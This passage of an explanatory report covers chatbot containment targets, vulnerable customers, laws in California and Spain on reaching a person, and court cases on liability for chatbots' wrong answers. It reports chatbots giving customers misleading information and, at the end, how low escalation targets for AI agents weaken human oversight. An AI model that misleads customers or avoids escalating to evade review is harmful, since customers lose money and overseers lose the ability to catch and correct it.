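The FCA found several firms that handled such cases well. Some had chatbots that sent any query about bereavement straight to a worker. Another firm programmed its chat to detect words linked to vulnerability and moved customers who used them into a high-priority queue. Keyword detection will miss customers who describe their problem in unexpected ways, so firms should use it in addition to a visible option to reach a person.

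Average figures for all vulnerable customers can also mislead. MoneyAge's *FCA encourages vulnerable customers to ‘open up’ to firms* reports that 44% of them had a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 42% of other customers. That small gap could hide much larger ones for some groups, because the category includes many people who have no trouble with a chatbot. Of the vulnerable customers who told their firm about their circumstances, 74% said staff asked the right questions, but only 58% said the firm acted to give them the support they needed.

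### When a person on the phone is the barrier

For some customers, automation and text are the easiest way to get help. In *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*, Stevens (2026) describes a test of a bank's in-app chat by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a UK charity. A tester posing as a customer said she was struggling with her mental health and that it was affecting her spending. Within about a minute, the chatbot detected this and passed her to a worker.

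The worker suggested a specialist team. When the tester said she wasn't comfortable using the phone, the worker transferred her to the team in the same chat, and she did not have to repeat her story. Stevens calls it some of the best support she has seen in the programme. The charity had worked with this bank for years, so the result shows what is possible but may not be typical. The support also depended on a quick handover, which a containment target would have discouraged.

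Older people benefit too. Trevor, an 85-year-old former engineer, told Age UK that ordering repeat prescriptions through an app makes his life a lot easier. A service like this can save a difficult trip for someone who can't easily leave home. Maureen, also 85, recommends AI tools with voice recognition for people whose hands shake.

Software may even understand some speakers better than staff do. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which speech recognisers trained on individual speakers outperformed human listeners on short phrases. Few firms could collect enough recordings to train a recogniser for each customer, but a customer's own phone might one day turn her speech into text before it reaches the firm.

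A firm would be wrong to send every customer over 75 to a phone queue. Many of them would rather use the app, and a younger customer with cerebral palsy may need the phone more than they do, or may need to avoid it.

### What to record and offer

Firms should ask customers what they need instead of guessing from their age or diagnosis. The FCA describes an online tool that lets customers declare their support needs, and an app that invites them to discuss their wellbeing, "whatever it is". Customers could choose settings such as "don't phone me", "give me more time" or "take me straight to a person". They should be able to see, change and delete these settings, which should apply in every channel so that customers only have to explain their needs once.

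One firm in the FCA's review instead calculated a vulnerability score from customers' transactions and chats. This may identify people who would never fill in a form, but the score can be wrong, and customers who don't know about it can't correct it. Using such a score to offer extra help is safer than using it to decide which channels a customer may use.

The firm should offer at least one spoken and one written channel, both leading to staff who can settle the problem. In the FCA's survey, 48% of firms offered vulnerable customers dedicated phone support and 44% offered dedicated email support. Customers dealing with fraud, bereavement or serious debt need a route that skips the bot, with a number that is easy to find. According to the FCA, customers found it difficult or impossible to find the right contact details in 19% of recent attempts to contact financial firms.

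Some customers will use a direct route to staff when they don't need it, and the firm can afford a good deal of this. In the earlier cost example, a handover cost $6 and a failure cost $24. Sending the 50 callers with impaired speech straight to staff would cost $300, while failing all of them would cost $1,200. If 100 other callers used the direct route unnecessarily, the total would rise to $900, which is still less than the cost of failing the 50.

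To find out who is having trouble, the firm should log each time the system asks a customer to repeat something, times out or fails to recognise a reply. It can then compare containment with confirmed resolution for customers who chose each setting. A group with high containment but few confirmed resolutions is probably giving up. The FCA criticises firms that rely on contact rates and waiting times, or that wait for complaints to reveal a problem. None of these would detect customers who have stopped trying, so the firm should also write to or phone some customers who no longer get in touch.

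Contacts that come through a direct route are intended transfers, so the firm should leave them out of its containment rate.

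## Meeting the laws on access to a person

Two new laws will require many large firms to put customers through to a person on request. Firms covered by Spain's Law 10/2025 have until 28 December 2026 to comply, and California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. A narrower California law, AB 578, has applied to food delivery since January 2026.

None of these laws sets a maximum containment rate, but each can limit the rate, because a customer who asks for a person and reaches one cannot count as contained. If every request succeeds, the highest possible rate is 100% minus the percentage of customers who ask. In the example with 10,000 conversations, 3,500 customers asked for a person, so the firm could have contained at most 65% if it had honoured every request, but it reported 75%.

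A firm can raise that ceiling by improving its bot so that fewer customers want a person, or by making the option to reach one harder to find. The three laws differ in how well they prevent the second.

| | California AB 1609 | California AB 578 | Spain's Law 10/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Food delivery platforms | Basic services of any size, and other large firms that sell to consumers |
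| How customers can ask | A "simple" feature, which can be a typed or spoken command | A "clear and conspicuous" feature | From the main menu, and at any point in the conversation |
| How soon they reach a person | Good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give an appointment within one business day | "Promptly", if the automated system can't deal with the problem | On average in under three minutes, for 95% of requests |
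| Right to a supervisor | No | No | Yes |

### California's AB 1609

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). CalMatters' database of California bills includes the final text (*AB 1609*, 2026). The law protects customers whose account address is in California. It applies to phone menus as well as chatbots, so a firm can't avoid it by removing its chatbot.

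During business hours, a firm must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. In June the bill still required the way to ask to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final law requires only "simple". A firm complies if customers can ask through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". A chatbot that connects customers to a person when they type "agent" would probably comply, even if nothing on the screen mentions that option.

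The firm must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day. The firm appears free to choose between the two, so a customer who asks on Friday afternoon may have to wait until Monday. Once a worker has answered, the firm must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail.

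Appointments can distort the containment rate. A chat that ends with a booking involves no transfer, so a firm may log it as contained. If the firm in the example booked appointments for all 3,500 customers who asked for a person, it could report 100% containment. It should count each booking as an escalation, and count the request as honoured only once the customer has spoken to someone.

The law also limits this duty to business hours, which it describes as ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days. If 30% of the 3,500 requests came outside those hours, the firm would have to honour only 2,450 of them. It could then lawfully contain 75.5% and keep its 75% target while turning away more than 1,000 people who asked for help in the evening or at the weekend.

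Firms also may not present a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably think the chatbot is human, the firm must clearly disclose that it is not.

AB 1609 exempts credit reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and phone and water services that comply with state utility rules. A patient who disputes a hospital bill therefore has no right under the law to reach a person. Customers can't easily leave some of the exempt organisations. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, computer outages and other events outside a firm's control.

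### Weak enforcement in California

Only a public prosecutor can enforce AB 1609, and customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A firm meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

The law does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a firm blocks 1,000 requests in a month and saves $6 on each, or $6,000 in total. If each blocked request is a violation, the firm could owe almost $10 million. If the blocking rule is a single violation, the firm would owe at most $5,000, less than it saved that month. Until a court settles this, a firm would be unwise to assume the lower figure, but the risk may not deter a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

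Prosecutors also have to find out that a firm is keeping customers from reaching a person. AB 1609 does not require firms to report how many people asked for a person or how many reached one. Earlier versions of the bill required firms to have a complaints process for customers who could not get help, but the legislature removed that requirement.

The bill changed considerably in the legislature. The version that the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced in January required firms to provide a live representative within five minutes. By April, the limit was 15 minutes and the bill required only a good-faith effort. The table compares the April version, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, with the final law.

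| | April 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Large firms with a customer service chatbot | Large firms with or without one |
| Way to ask for a person | "Clear and conspicuous" | "Simple" |
| Who chooses between an immediate connection and an appointment | The customer | The firm |
| Who chooses between text, email and phone | The customer | The firm |
| Estimate of the waiting time | Required | Not required |
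| Power for the attorney general to write detailed rules | Yes | No |
| Exception where time pressure on staff might lead to fraud or financial harm | Yes | No |

Most of these changes favour firms, but the one in the last row helps customers, because almost any firm could have claimed that time limits increased the risk of fraud.

### Food delivery under AB 578

AB 578 requires food delivery platforms to offer a clear and conspicuous way to contact a person. According to CalMatters' *AB 578* (2025), a platform may use an automated system first, but it must let the customer promptly reach a person if that system can't deal with their concern. Restaurant Times (2026) reports that the law took effect in January 2026 and covers companies such as Uber Eats and DoorDash.

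The law sets no time limit, and "promptly" is open to interpretation. In other ways it is stronger than AB 1609. Customers must be able to see the option, and the platform's duty depends on whether the automated system dealt with the problem as well as on whether the customer knew the right word to type. A platform that counts every silent customer as a success would struggle to show that it meets this duty.

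AB 578 also requires a full refund if an order never arrives or is the wrong one, unless the customer was responsible or the platform finds evidence of possible fraud. This reduces what a platform can gain by wearing customers down. In Dukes and Zhu's model, a firm profits from hassle because people abandon valid claims. Under AB 578, the platform owes the money anyway, so the cheapest lawful policy may be to let the bot pay the refund at once, in which case a high containment rate would be good for customers too.

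### Spain's Law 10/2025

Spain's law is much stricter. It covers firms of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy, transport and post. It also covers other firms that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Foreign firms selling in Spain must also comply.

According to the text in BOE, Spain's official gazette, a firm may not use automated systems as its only form of customer service. A chatbot must let customers ask for a person from the main menu and at any point in the conversation. A rule that transfers customers only on their third request, like the one in Vonage's guide, would be hard to defend. The person must answer in real time. Firms must also accept queries by post, phone and at least one electronic channel, so they cannot serve customers only through an app.

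A customer who is unhappy with the worker's help can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same conversation. If the firm can't arrange this within three minutes, it may contact the customer later the same working day. Firms also may not cut off a customer because the wait is long, which would rule out queue limits like those Comerica's contractor and HMRC used.

The time limit is awkwardly worded. Firms must guarantee that 95% of requests for a person are answered "on average" in under three minutes. Read strictly, this means that 95 of every 100 customers wait less than three minutes. But a firm might argue that it can leave out the slowest 5% and average the rest. If 60 customers waited one minute and 35 waited six, the average would be about 2.8 minutes, and the firm would pass even though more than a third of its customers had waited twice the limit. *Píldoras legales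 sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), from the law firm Clifford Chance, repeats both conditions in its summary without explaining how they fit together. A firm that meets the strict reading also complies under the looser one.

Averaging over a long period can hide bad service too. The law requires firms to evaluate their service every year. If a firm received the same number of requests each month, and its customers waited two minutes from January to November and ten minutes in December, its annual average would be 2.7 minutes.

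Spain also limits when a firm can treat a customer's silence as a sign that a case is resolved. If a customer submits an incomplete query or complaint, the firm must allow at least ten working days for the missing details before it can treat the matter as resolved. Some suppliers' software treats cases as resolved after 24 or 72 hours, so a Spanish firm that uses those figures in its compliance reports could count cases as closed too early. The firm also must not send a satisfaction survey until it has resolved the case, so it can't rely on a rating collected halfway through a chat.

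### Spain's duties to vulnerable customers

In Spain, people aged 65 and over and disabled people get priority on the phone. A firm must offer deaf customers a written messaging service or a video sign-language interpreter alongside the phone, and the customer chooses which. Vulnerable customers, especially disabled customers, can choose their communication format, and the firm must take their digital skills into account.

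Customers do not need to prove that they are vulnerable. If they make it known, the firm must presume it.

The firm must train the people who design and manage its automated systems, as well as its frontline staff, to serve vulnerable customers. This is sensible because a designer who sets a two-second limit for spoken answers can shut out more people than any one frontline worker.

These duties make it risky to set a single containment target for all customers. A firm might meet its overall time limit while deaf customers wait far longer for an interpreter, so it should measure access separately for each group.

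### Proof, audits and the softer rules for banks and telecoms

In Spain, the firm has to prove that it complied. It must keep records of its yearly evaluation for five years and hire an accredited auditor to check that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. It must publish the evaluation method and the audit on its website. Smaller providers of basic services can do this every two years. Consumer authorities can impose penalties under Spain's general consumer law.

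The 95% figure leaves out requests the software failed to recognise, so an auditor would also have to listen to a sample of calls.

Spain's earlier experience supports such checks. Before the new law, Spanish consumer law already required firms with phone or electronic customer service to guarantee direct personal attention. According to the new law's preamble, customers still had to call repeatedly and sometimes reached untrained staff who gave conflicting information. The preamble also says that many people would not have complained to consumer authorities if firms had served them better. This is the lawmakers' case for their law, not an independent study, but it suggests that a right with no time limit or audit may change little. The word "promptly" in AB 578 could have the same weakness.

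The rules are softer for telecoms companies and banks. Telecoms companies may use automated answering as long as they "ultimately" provide a person, and their customers have no right to a supervisor. Banks must also offer a person, but they only have to answer calls as quickly as their staff and technology allow. The new law's audits do not apply to banks, which financial regulators supervise instead. Customers cannot file a formal complaint with a bank by phone, which is hard on people who struggle with writing or websites. Clifford Chance also criticises the state for setting much weaker standards for its own service to citizens than for private firms.

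The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives firms 12 months to adapt. This suggests a deadline of 28 December 2026, although Clifford Chance gives 27 December. The law's preamble still mentions six months, but the binding provision sets 12.

### Other rules in Europe, the US and Brazil

The European Union gives people a right to human intervention when they arrange financial services at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, which member states have had to apply since June 2026, a customer using a lender's chatbot or other online tool can ask for a person before signing a contract. After signing, the right applies only in justified cases. A lender must therefore set its containment target for loan applications low enough to allow every such request, but it has more freedom in setting the target for existing borrowers.

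Outside finance, EU consumer law requires online sellers to give buyers a phone number and email address before a purchase, but it does not require a person to answer within a set time. The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act package on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it, so it does not yet bind any firm.

In the UK, the Consumer Duty requires financial firms to provide support that meets customers' needs and does not put unreasonable barriers in their way. It sets no maximum time that a customer can wait to reach a person. A bank can therefore choose its own containment target, but it must be able to show the FCA that customers, including vulnerable ones, get good results.

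The US has no federal equivalent of AB 1609. President Joe Biden complained of "doom loops" in customer service in 2024. In 2025 two senators proposed a bill that would require call centres to say whether an agent is an AI, and would then let customers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the US. In June 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

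Brazil has regulated access to a person for much longer. A 2008 decree required firms in regulated industries to offer a person in the first phone menu and in every submenu. A 2022 decree replaced it and guarantees a person on the phone for at least eight hours a day. A firm can fully automate its phone line for the rest of the day, so its containment rate during those hours is weak evidence of whether customers wanted a person.

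### The case for a legal right

The Communications Workers of America's District 9, which sponsored AB 1609, argues that people's health, jobs or basic needs can depend on getting an answer from a person. A coalition of unions gives the example of a patient who can't reach a pharmacist. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group, said that people stuck with robots need "real humans offering real help", according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Lawmaker proposes guaranteed access to human customer service*.

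Nine of the ten supporters that the Senate committee listed were labour organisations, and unions also want to protect jobs. That interest is a reason to check their claims about chatbots, but a law that benefits workers can also benefit customers.

The economic argument for a right to reach a person is stronger than the rhetoric on either side. Customers often bear most of the losses from a bot's errors, and the right lets them, rather than the firm, decide whether to talk to a person.

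Customers will sometimes choose badly. Using the earlier costs of $6 for a handover and $24 for an error, a handover wastes $4.80 on average if the bot has a 95% chance of solving the problem. It saves $6 on average if the chance is only 50%. Honouring every request therefore lowers total costs if more than about 44% of those who ask have the harder kind of problem. That seems likely where customers ask after the bot has failed, and less likely where they ask out of habit before describing the problem.

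### The case against

Industry groups object mainly to the cost, the time limits and the use of one rule for very different services. In a June 2026 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned that AB 1609 would create significant compliance costs, raise prices and possibly make service worse (CalChamber, 2026).

The cost need not be large. In the example, putting through the 1,000 customers who asked for a person and never reached one would cost $6,000 a month, or 60 cents for each of the 10,000 conversations. A firm that has cut its staff and has to rehire would pay more. Software may lower the cost a little. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, though a firm still needs someone to take the call.

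Opponents also argue that time limits make staff rush, which leads to mistakes and weaker security checks. The history of average handle time shows that this can happen. But AB 1609 limits how long customers wait, not how long a worker may spend with them. A firm can meet the limits by hiring enough staff or offering appointments, and the danger is greatest in a firm that tries to meet them without doing either.

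InternetWorks, a group representing internet companies, told the Senate committee that the bill would treat a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike. It also argued that secure online tools can be safer than a phone call when customers have to prove their identity or share documents. The security argument is good, and the final law does not force firms to open a phone line if they don't have one. The law also leaves out services that offer a free option. That wording could exempt too many services, because a firm with both free and paid plans might claim that none of its customers are covered.

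InternetWorks also warned that a firm might drop a useful chatbot to avoid the duty to provide staff. The final law covers large firms with or without a bot, so most of them would gain nothing by dropping one. A firm could still move customers to email or a web form, where the 15-minute limit does not apply, and service might get worse.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised the five-minute version as too rigid and said that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's aims. The legislature dealt with the first objection by allowing 15 minutes or an appointment. It did less about enforcement, since the good-faith standard and the lack of reporting make violations harder to prove.

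Any fixed limit will suit some cases badly. Fifteen minutes is far too long to wait while a thief is emptying your account, but a customer who wants to change a delivery due next month could wait longer. A firm should treat the legal limit as a minimum standard and set shorter limits for urgent problems.

### Complying on paper

A firm can meet many of these rules and still discourage people from asking for a person. In California, a chatbot might accept a request and then spend 14 minutes asking questions and suggesting solutions. If the customer gives up, the firm can say it was about to connect her. Spain's three-minute limit leaves less time for this. In both places, the firm should start the clock at the first request and put the customer in the queue at once, even if the bot keeps suggesting solutions while she waits.

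Call-back appointments can also keep customers from reaching a person. A nurse whose call-back is set for 10 a.m. the next day may be unable to answer, and the firm may then close her case. Letting customers choose the time would prevent much of this, but AB 1609 does not require it. The share of appointments that end without a conversation would show how serious the problem is.

The person who answers may also lack the power to help. AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a person who provides service or support, but it does not require that person to be able to issue a refund or correct a bill. A firm could comply by sending every request to a worker who cannot issue refunds. Spanish law gives customers the right to a supervisor, which helps, but it does not say what the supervisor must be able to do.

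Some firms may define a request for a person too narrowly. "Agent" and "can someone please call me?" are both obvious requests, but software that looks for a list of keywords will miss the second. A language model can recognise many more ways of asking, so large firms have little excuse for relying on keywords alone.

Managers have less reason to use any of these methods if the firm pays their bonuses on confirmed resolutions instead of containment.

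## Answering for what the chatbot says

When a chatbot handles a customer's question without passing it to an employee, no worker is there to correct a wrong answer, and the firm may have to compensate a customer who acts on it. Employers generally answer for their staff's mistakes too, but a worker who misremembers a refund rule misleads only the customers she speaks to, while a chatbot can mislead everyone who asks until somebody notices. As the containment rate rises, the firm may have to defend more of these answers.

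### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers. Its chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same answer linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling.

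Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still did not pay, though it says it offered a $200 coupon.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline never explained its argument, so the famous version is the tribunal's paraphrase.

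Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Its statement was misleading, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

The tribunal calculated that Moffatt should have paid 979.48 Canadian dollars for the two flights and awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest and the $125 tribunal fee brought the total to $812.02. The award looks $10 too low, because the two fares in the decision add up to $1,640.36 but the tribunal used a total of $1,630.36.

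The decision binds no other court. It comes from a small-claims tribunal that worked from written submissions, with Moffatt acting without a lawyer and an employee representing the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among law scholars (Low and Hedley, 2024), Hedley calls it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem only superficially. The decision also leaves open whether a firm can protect itself through its contract terms, because Air Canada relied on its terms but did not supply the relevant text.

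### Decisions since then

A German court reached a similar result in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own commercial acts. The clinic said the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court found that the clinic had enough control over it, partly because the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the association complained. The court compared the chatbot to an online generator of legal documents, which also produces text without a person deciding on each reply. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) similarly describes the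 Canadian decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the two cases as signs that judges will hold a chatbot to the same standards as any other content on a firm's website. That forecast is reasonable, but two decisions under different laws are weak evidence for it. The Hamm judgment was also not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

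In a second German case, LG München I (2026), a Munich court ordered Google to stop showing AI summaries in its search engine that wrongly linked two publishing companies to fraud, and held that the summaries were Google's own statements. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling as "the accountability we need". The ruling supports the reasoning in Moffatt only indirectly, because the plaintiffs were the subjects of the false statements, not customers who had relied on them.

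The main contrary decision comes from China. A general-purpose chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus in answer to a question about admissions. It then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim because the promise did not express the provider's intentions, the user could not reasonably rely on it, and the provider had taken reasonable care.

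The Hangzhou decision probably gives little protection to a firm whose chatbot misstates the firm's refund policy. The provider in that case could not check every fact about every university, but an airline knows its own fares and puts a chatbot on its website to explain them. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from this and other Chinese rulings that courts will expect more of a provider with more control and more commercial benefit. A firm that runs its own customer-service chatbot would have a lot of both.

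### Four ways to bring a claim

The same wrong answer can lead to different claims, and they differ in who can sue and what the customer gets.

| Legal route | What the claimant has to show | What a successful claim brings |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | Compensation for the loss |
| Contract | A promise that the firm appeared to stand behind | What the chatbot promised, or its value |
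| Unfair or deceptive practice | A misleading statement likely to affect customers' decisions | Often an order to stop or a penalty, with nothing for the customer |
| Sector rules, such as those for banks | A breach of a duty specific to the industry | Depends on the rule and the complaints body |

Suppose a chatbot promises a customer 80% off a $1,000 sofa and the shop refuses to honour it. If the promise is a binding contract, she can claim the $800 discount. If she can claim only for misrepresentation, she may get no more than she lost by relying on the promise, such as $50 spent on hiring a van. In Moffatt the two amounts were almost the same, because the tribunal measured the loss by the reduced fare the chatbot had said was available.

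In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should use contract law, through the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a firm to an agent's promise if the firm's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the agent could make it. A branded chatbot on an official help page fits this fairly well, but the doctrine doesn't help every customer. Hinojosa describes a social media post about a small British shop whose customer reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who has to work that hard for a discount has good reason to doubt it is genuine.

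US courts have yet to settle whether companies must answer for what their chatbots say. In December 2024 a federal court in California ruled on a claim over assurances from the customer-service chatbot of the publishing platform Substack. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) sums up the answer as "Maybe, but not in this particular case". A business owner has since sued OpenAI, arguing among other things that the company should be bound by a contract that ChatGPT tried to sign, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*.

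The association in the Hamm case used the third route, unfair competition law, so it did not have to find a patient who had lost money. In the US, Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that state chatbot laws set penalties for each violation and leave enforcement mostly to public authorities. Many of these laws require a firm to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but that requirement does not address wrong answers. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue, but it excludes chatbots used only for customer service.

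Banks face additional rules. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in a report on bank chatbots that a bank could break federal consumer law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was exercising a legal right. The report was research and created no new duties. The laws it described still apply, but the bureau dropped its case against Comerica in 2025, which suggests that it is now less likely to take banks to court.

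In the Netherlands, a customer can take such a complaint to Kifid, the financial disputes body. A customer of the online bank bunq wanted to stop a company from taking money from her account, and the bank's chatbot suggested several options, including moving the balance to her savings account. That account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and for more than two months she could not use all her money. She claimed €8,159.66, but Kifid (2026) rejected the claim because the chat log showed that the chatbot had told her, straight after the suggestion, that she had two withdrawals left that month. Kifid treated the chatbot's warning as the bank's own, so the same reasoning could make a bank liable if its chatbot gives no such warning.

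In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025), Dutch regulators also say that firms in every industry must ensure their chatbots do not give "incorrect, evasive or misleading information". The Dutch consumer authority, ACM (2026), planned to finish joint guidelines in autumn 2026.

### Disclaimers, correct pages and blaming the supplier

Many firms warn under the chat window that AI can make mistakes. The clinic in the Hamm case argued that the public already knows this. The court disagreed, finding that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot if it expected patients to distrust it. The Munich court noted that Google's summaries would lose much of their value if users had to check every source. The Hangzhou court, however, counted conspicuous warnings in the provider's favour.

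None of these courts considered a customer-service chatbot that gave a clear warning about the point in dispute. A warning such as "Check with our staff before you book a bereavement fare" would probably protect a firm better than a general notice. It would also protect the customer, but only if she could reach the staff, so a firm that relies on such a warning has to accept a lower containment rate.

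A correct statement elsewhere on the website has been a weak defence. In Moffatt, the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part to trust. Accurate doctor profiles on the clinic's website did not help the clinic either. bunq succeeded because its chatbot gave the correct information in the same conversation, next to the advice it qualified. Designers are therefore safer putting an important condition in the answer itself than behind a link.

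The clinic also pointed out that an outside company had built the chatbot and trained it using only accurate material. This made no difference, because German competition law makes a firm responsible for its contractors. In Out-Law News, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects courts to hold the business that deploys a chatbot responsible, since it is better placed than a customer to ensure accurate answers.

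The Hamm court did not decide whether a firm is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, because the questions in that case were neutral.

### How supplier contracts divide the loss

A firm that has to compensate a customer may be able to recover some of the money from its software supplier. This depends on the contract's indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses, and its liability cap, which limits the total. Suppliers often set the cap at the fees the client paid over the previous year, and their indemnities may cover only specific risks, such as copyright claims.

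Suppose a firm pays its chatbot supplier $60,000 a year, and the chatbot gives 400 customers a wrong refund rule that costs each of them $650. If all of them claim, the firm owes $260,000. If the supplier has agreed to indemnify the firm for wrong answers, up to one year's fees, the supplier pays $60,000 and the firm pays the remaining $200,000. If the indemnity covers only copyright claims, the firm would probably pay everything. The customers can claim from the firm either way, because they are not party to its contract with the supplier.

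A fair contract would divide losses by cause. The firm should pay if its help page was out of date, and the supplier should pay if the chatbot misread a correct page. To prove the cause, the firm needs the full transcripts and a dated copy of every page the chatbot used. Firms that pay per resolution should also ask for a refund of the fee when the answer was wrong, since a customer who believes a wrong answer and leaves satisfied looks like a successful resolution.

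### When liability makes a handover cheaper

Expected liability raises the error cost used in the handover rule. Suppose a handover costs $6, and a customer who wins a claim over a wrong answer costs the firm $800, roughly the total in Moffatt. If the chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong and every misled customer claims and wins, each answer costs the firm $40 on average, so handing over is much cheaper. If only one misled customer in 50 claims and wins, the average falls to 80 cents, and the firm saves money by letting the chatbot answer.

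The table shows how often the chatbot can be wrong before liability alone makes a handover cheaper.

| Misled customers who claim and win | Average liability per wrong answer | Handover is cheaper if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $800 | 0.75% |
| 15% | $120 | 5% |
| 2% | $16 | 37.5% |
| 0.5% | $4 | Never |

With 1,000 such questions and a 5% error rate, the chatbot misleads 50 people, who lose $32,500 in total if each loses $650. Handing all 1,000 questions to a person would cost the firm $6,000, while the one customer who claims costs it $800, so a firm that considered only its legal bills would keep every question with the chatbot.

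A firm can even have a financial incentive to let its chatbot mislead customers. In a case like Moffatt's, the firm has already collected the money the customer loses, and it keeps that money if the customer does not make a claim. Complaints and lost business work against this incentive.

### Why few customers claim

Moffatt waited 15 months from booking to decision, and had to write to the airline repeatedly, prepare a case and pay a $125 fee in advance. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but a customer who closes the chat window without one may have no proof of what the chatbot said. Many customers never find out that it was wrong.

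Filing a claim for a smaller sum makes little financial sense. Suppose a customer has a 70% chance of winning and loses the $125 fee if she fails. On a $650 claim, she would gain about $418 on average, or $21 an hour if the case takes 20 hours. On a $50 claim, she would lose an average of $2.50, before counting her time.

The number of court cases is a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people. CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports that unreliable information from AI customer service was a common complaint to the China Consumers Association in the first half of 2026. Yet CTILS describes the Hangzhou case, which the court decided only a few months earlier, as China's first on a provider's liability for AI hallucinations.

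Consumer associations and regulators can make up for some of this, because one case can cover every customer who might get the same answer. The Hamm court ordered the clinic to pay only the costs of the lawsuit and €260 plus interest for the association's warning letter, but it threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each further culpable violation. The maximum fine would pay for more than 41,000 handovers at €6 each. But the order covers only claims about the doctors' specialist titles, and patients who booked because of those claims get nothing from it.

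## Escalation targets for AI agents and what they do to human oversight

Firms also use AI agents to process invoices, settle insurance claims and write code, while staff handle the cases that the agents escalate. Managers often track how many cases need a person, which measures the same thing as the containment rate. A target for keeping that number low can weaken human oversight, meaning people's ability to see, check and correct what an automated system does, because people learn of many problems only when an agent escalates them.

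### The same measure in office work and programming

Accounts departments use "touchless processing" to mean the share of invoices that go from arrival to payment without anyone handling them. Banks and insurers use "straight-through processing" for much the same thing. For agents that write code or do office tasks, common terms are "autonomy rate" (the share of tasks an agent finishes without help) and "intervention rate" (the share in which a person steps in). In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses "coverage" for the share of an agent's actions that a safety filter allows without asking a person.

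If an agent handles 1,000 invoices and staff have to deal with 80 of them, the touchless rate is 92% and the intervention rate is 8%. Setting a touchless target of 95% therefore also sets an intervention target of 5%.

The intervention rate can also include cases in which the agent did not ask for help. If a programmer notices that an agent is about to delete the wrong folder and stops it, the rate goes up. A team with a low target therefore has a reason to watch its agents less closely.

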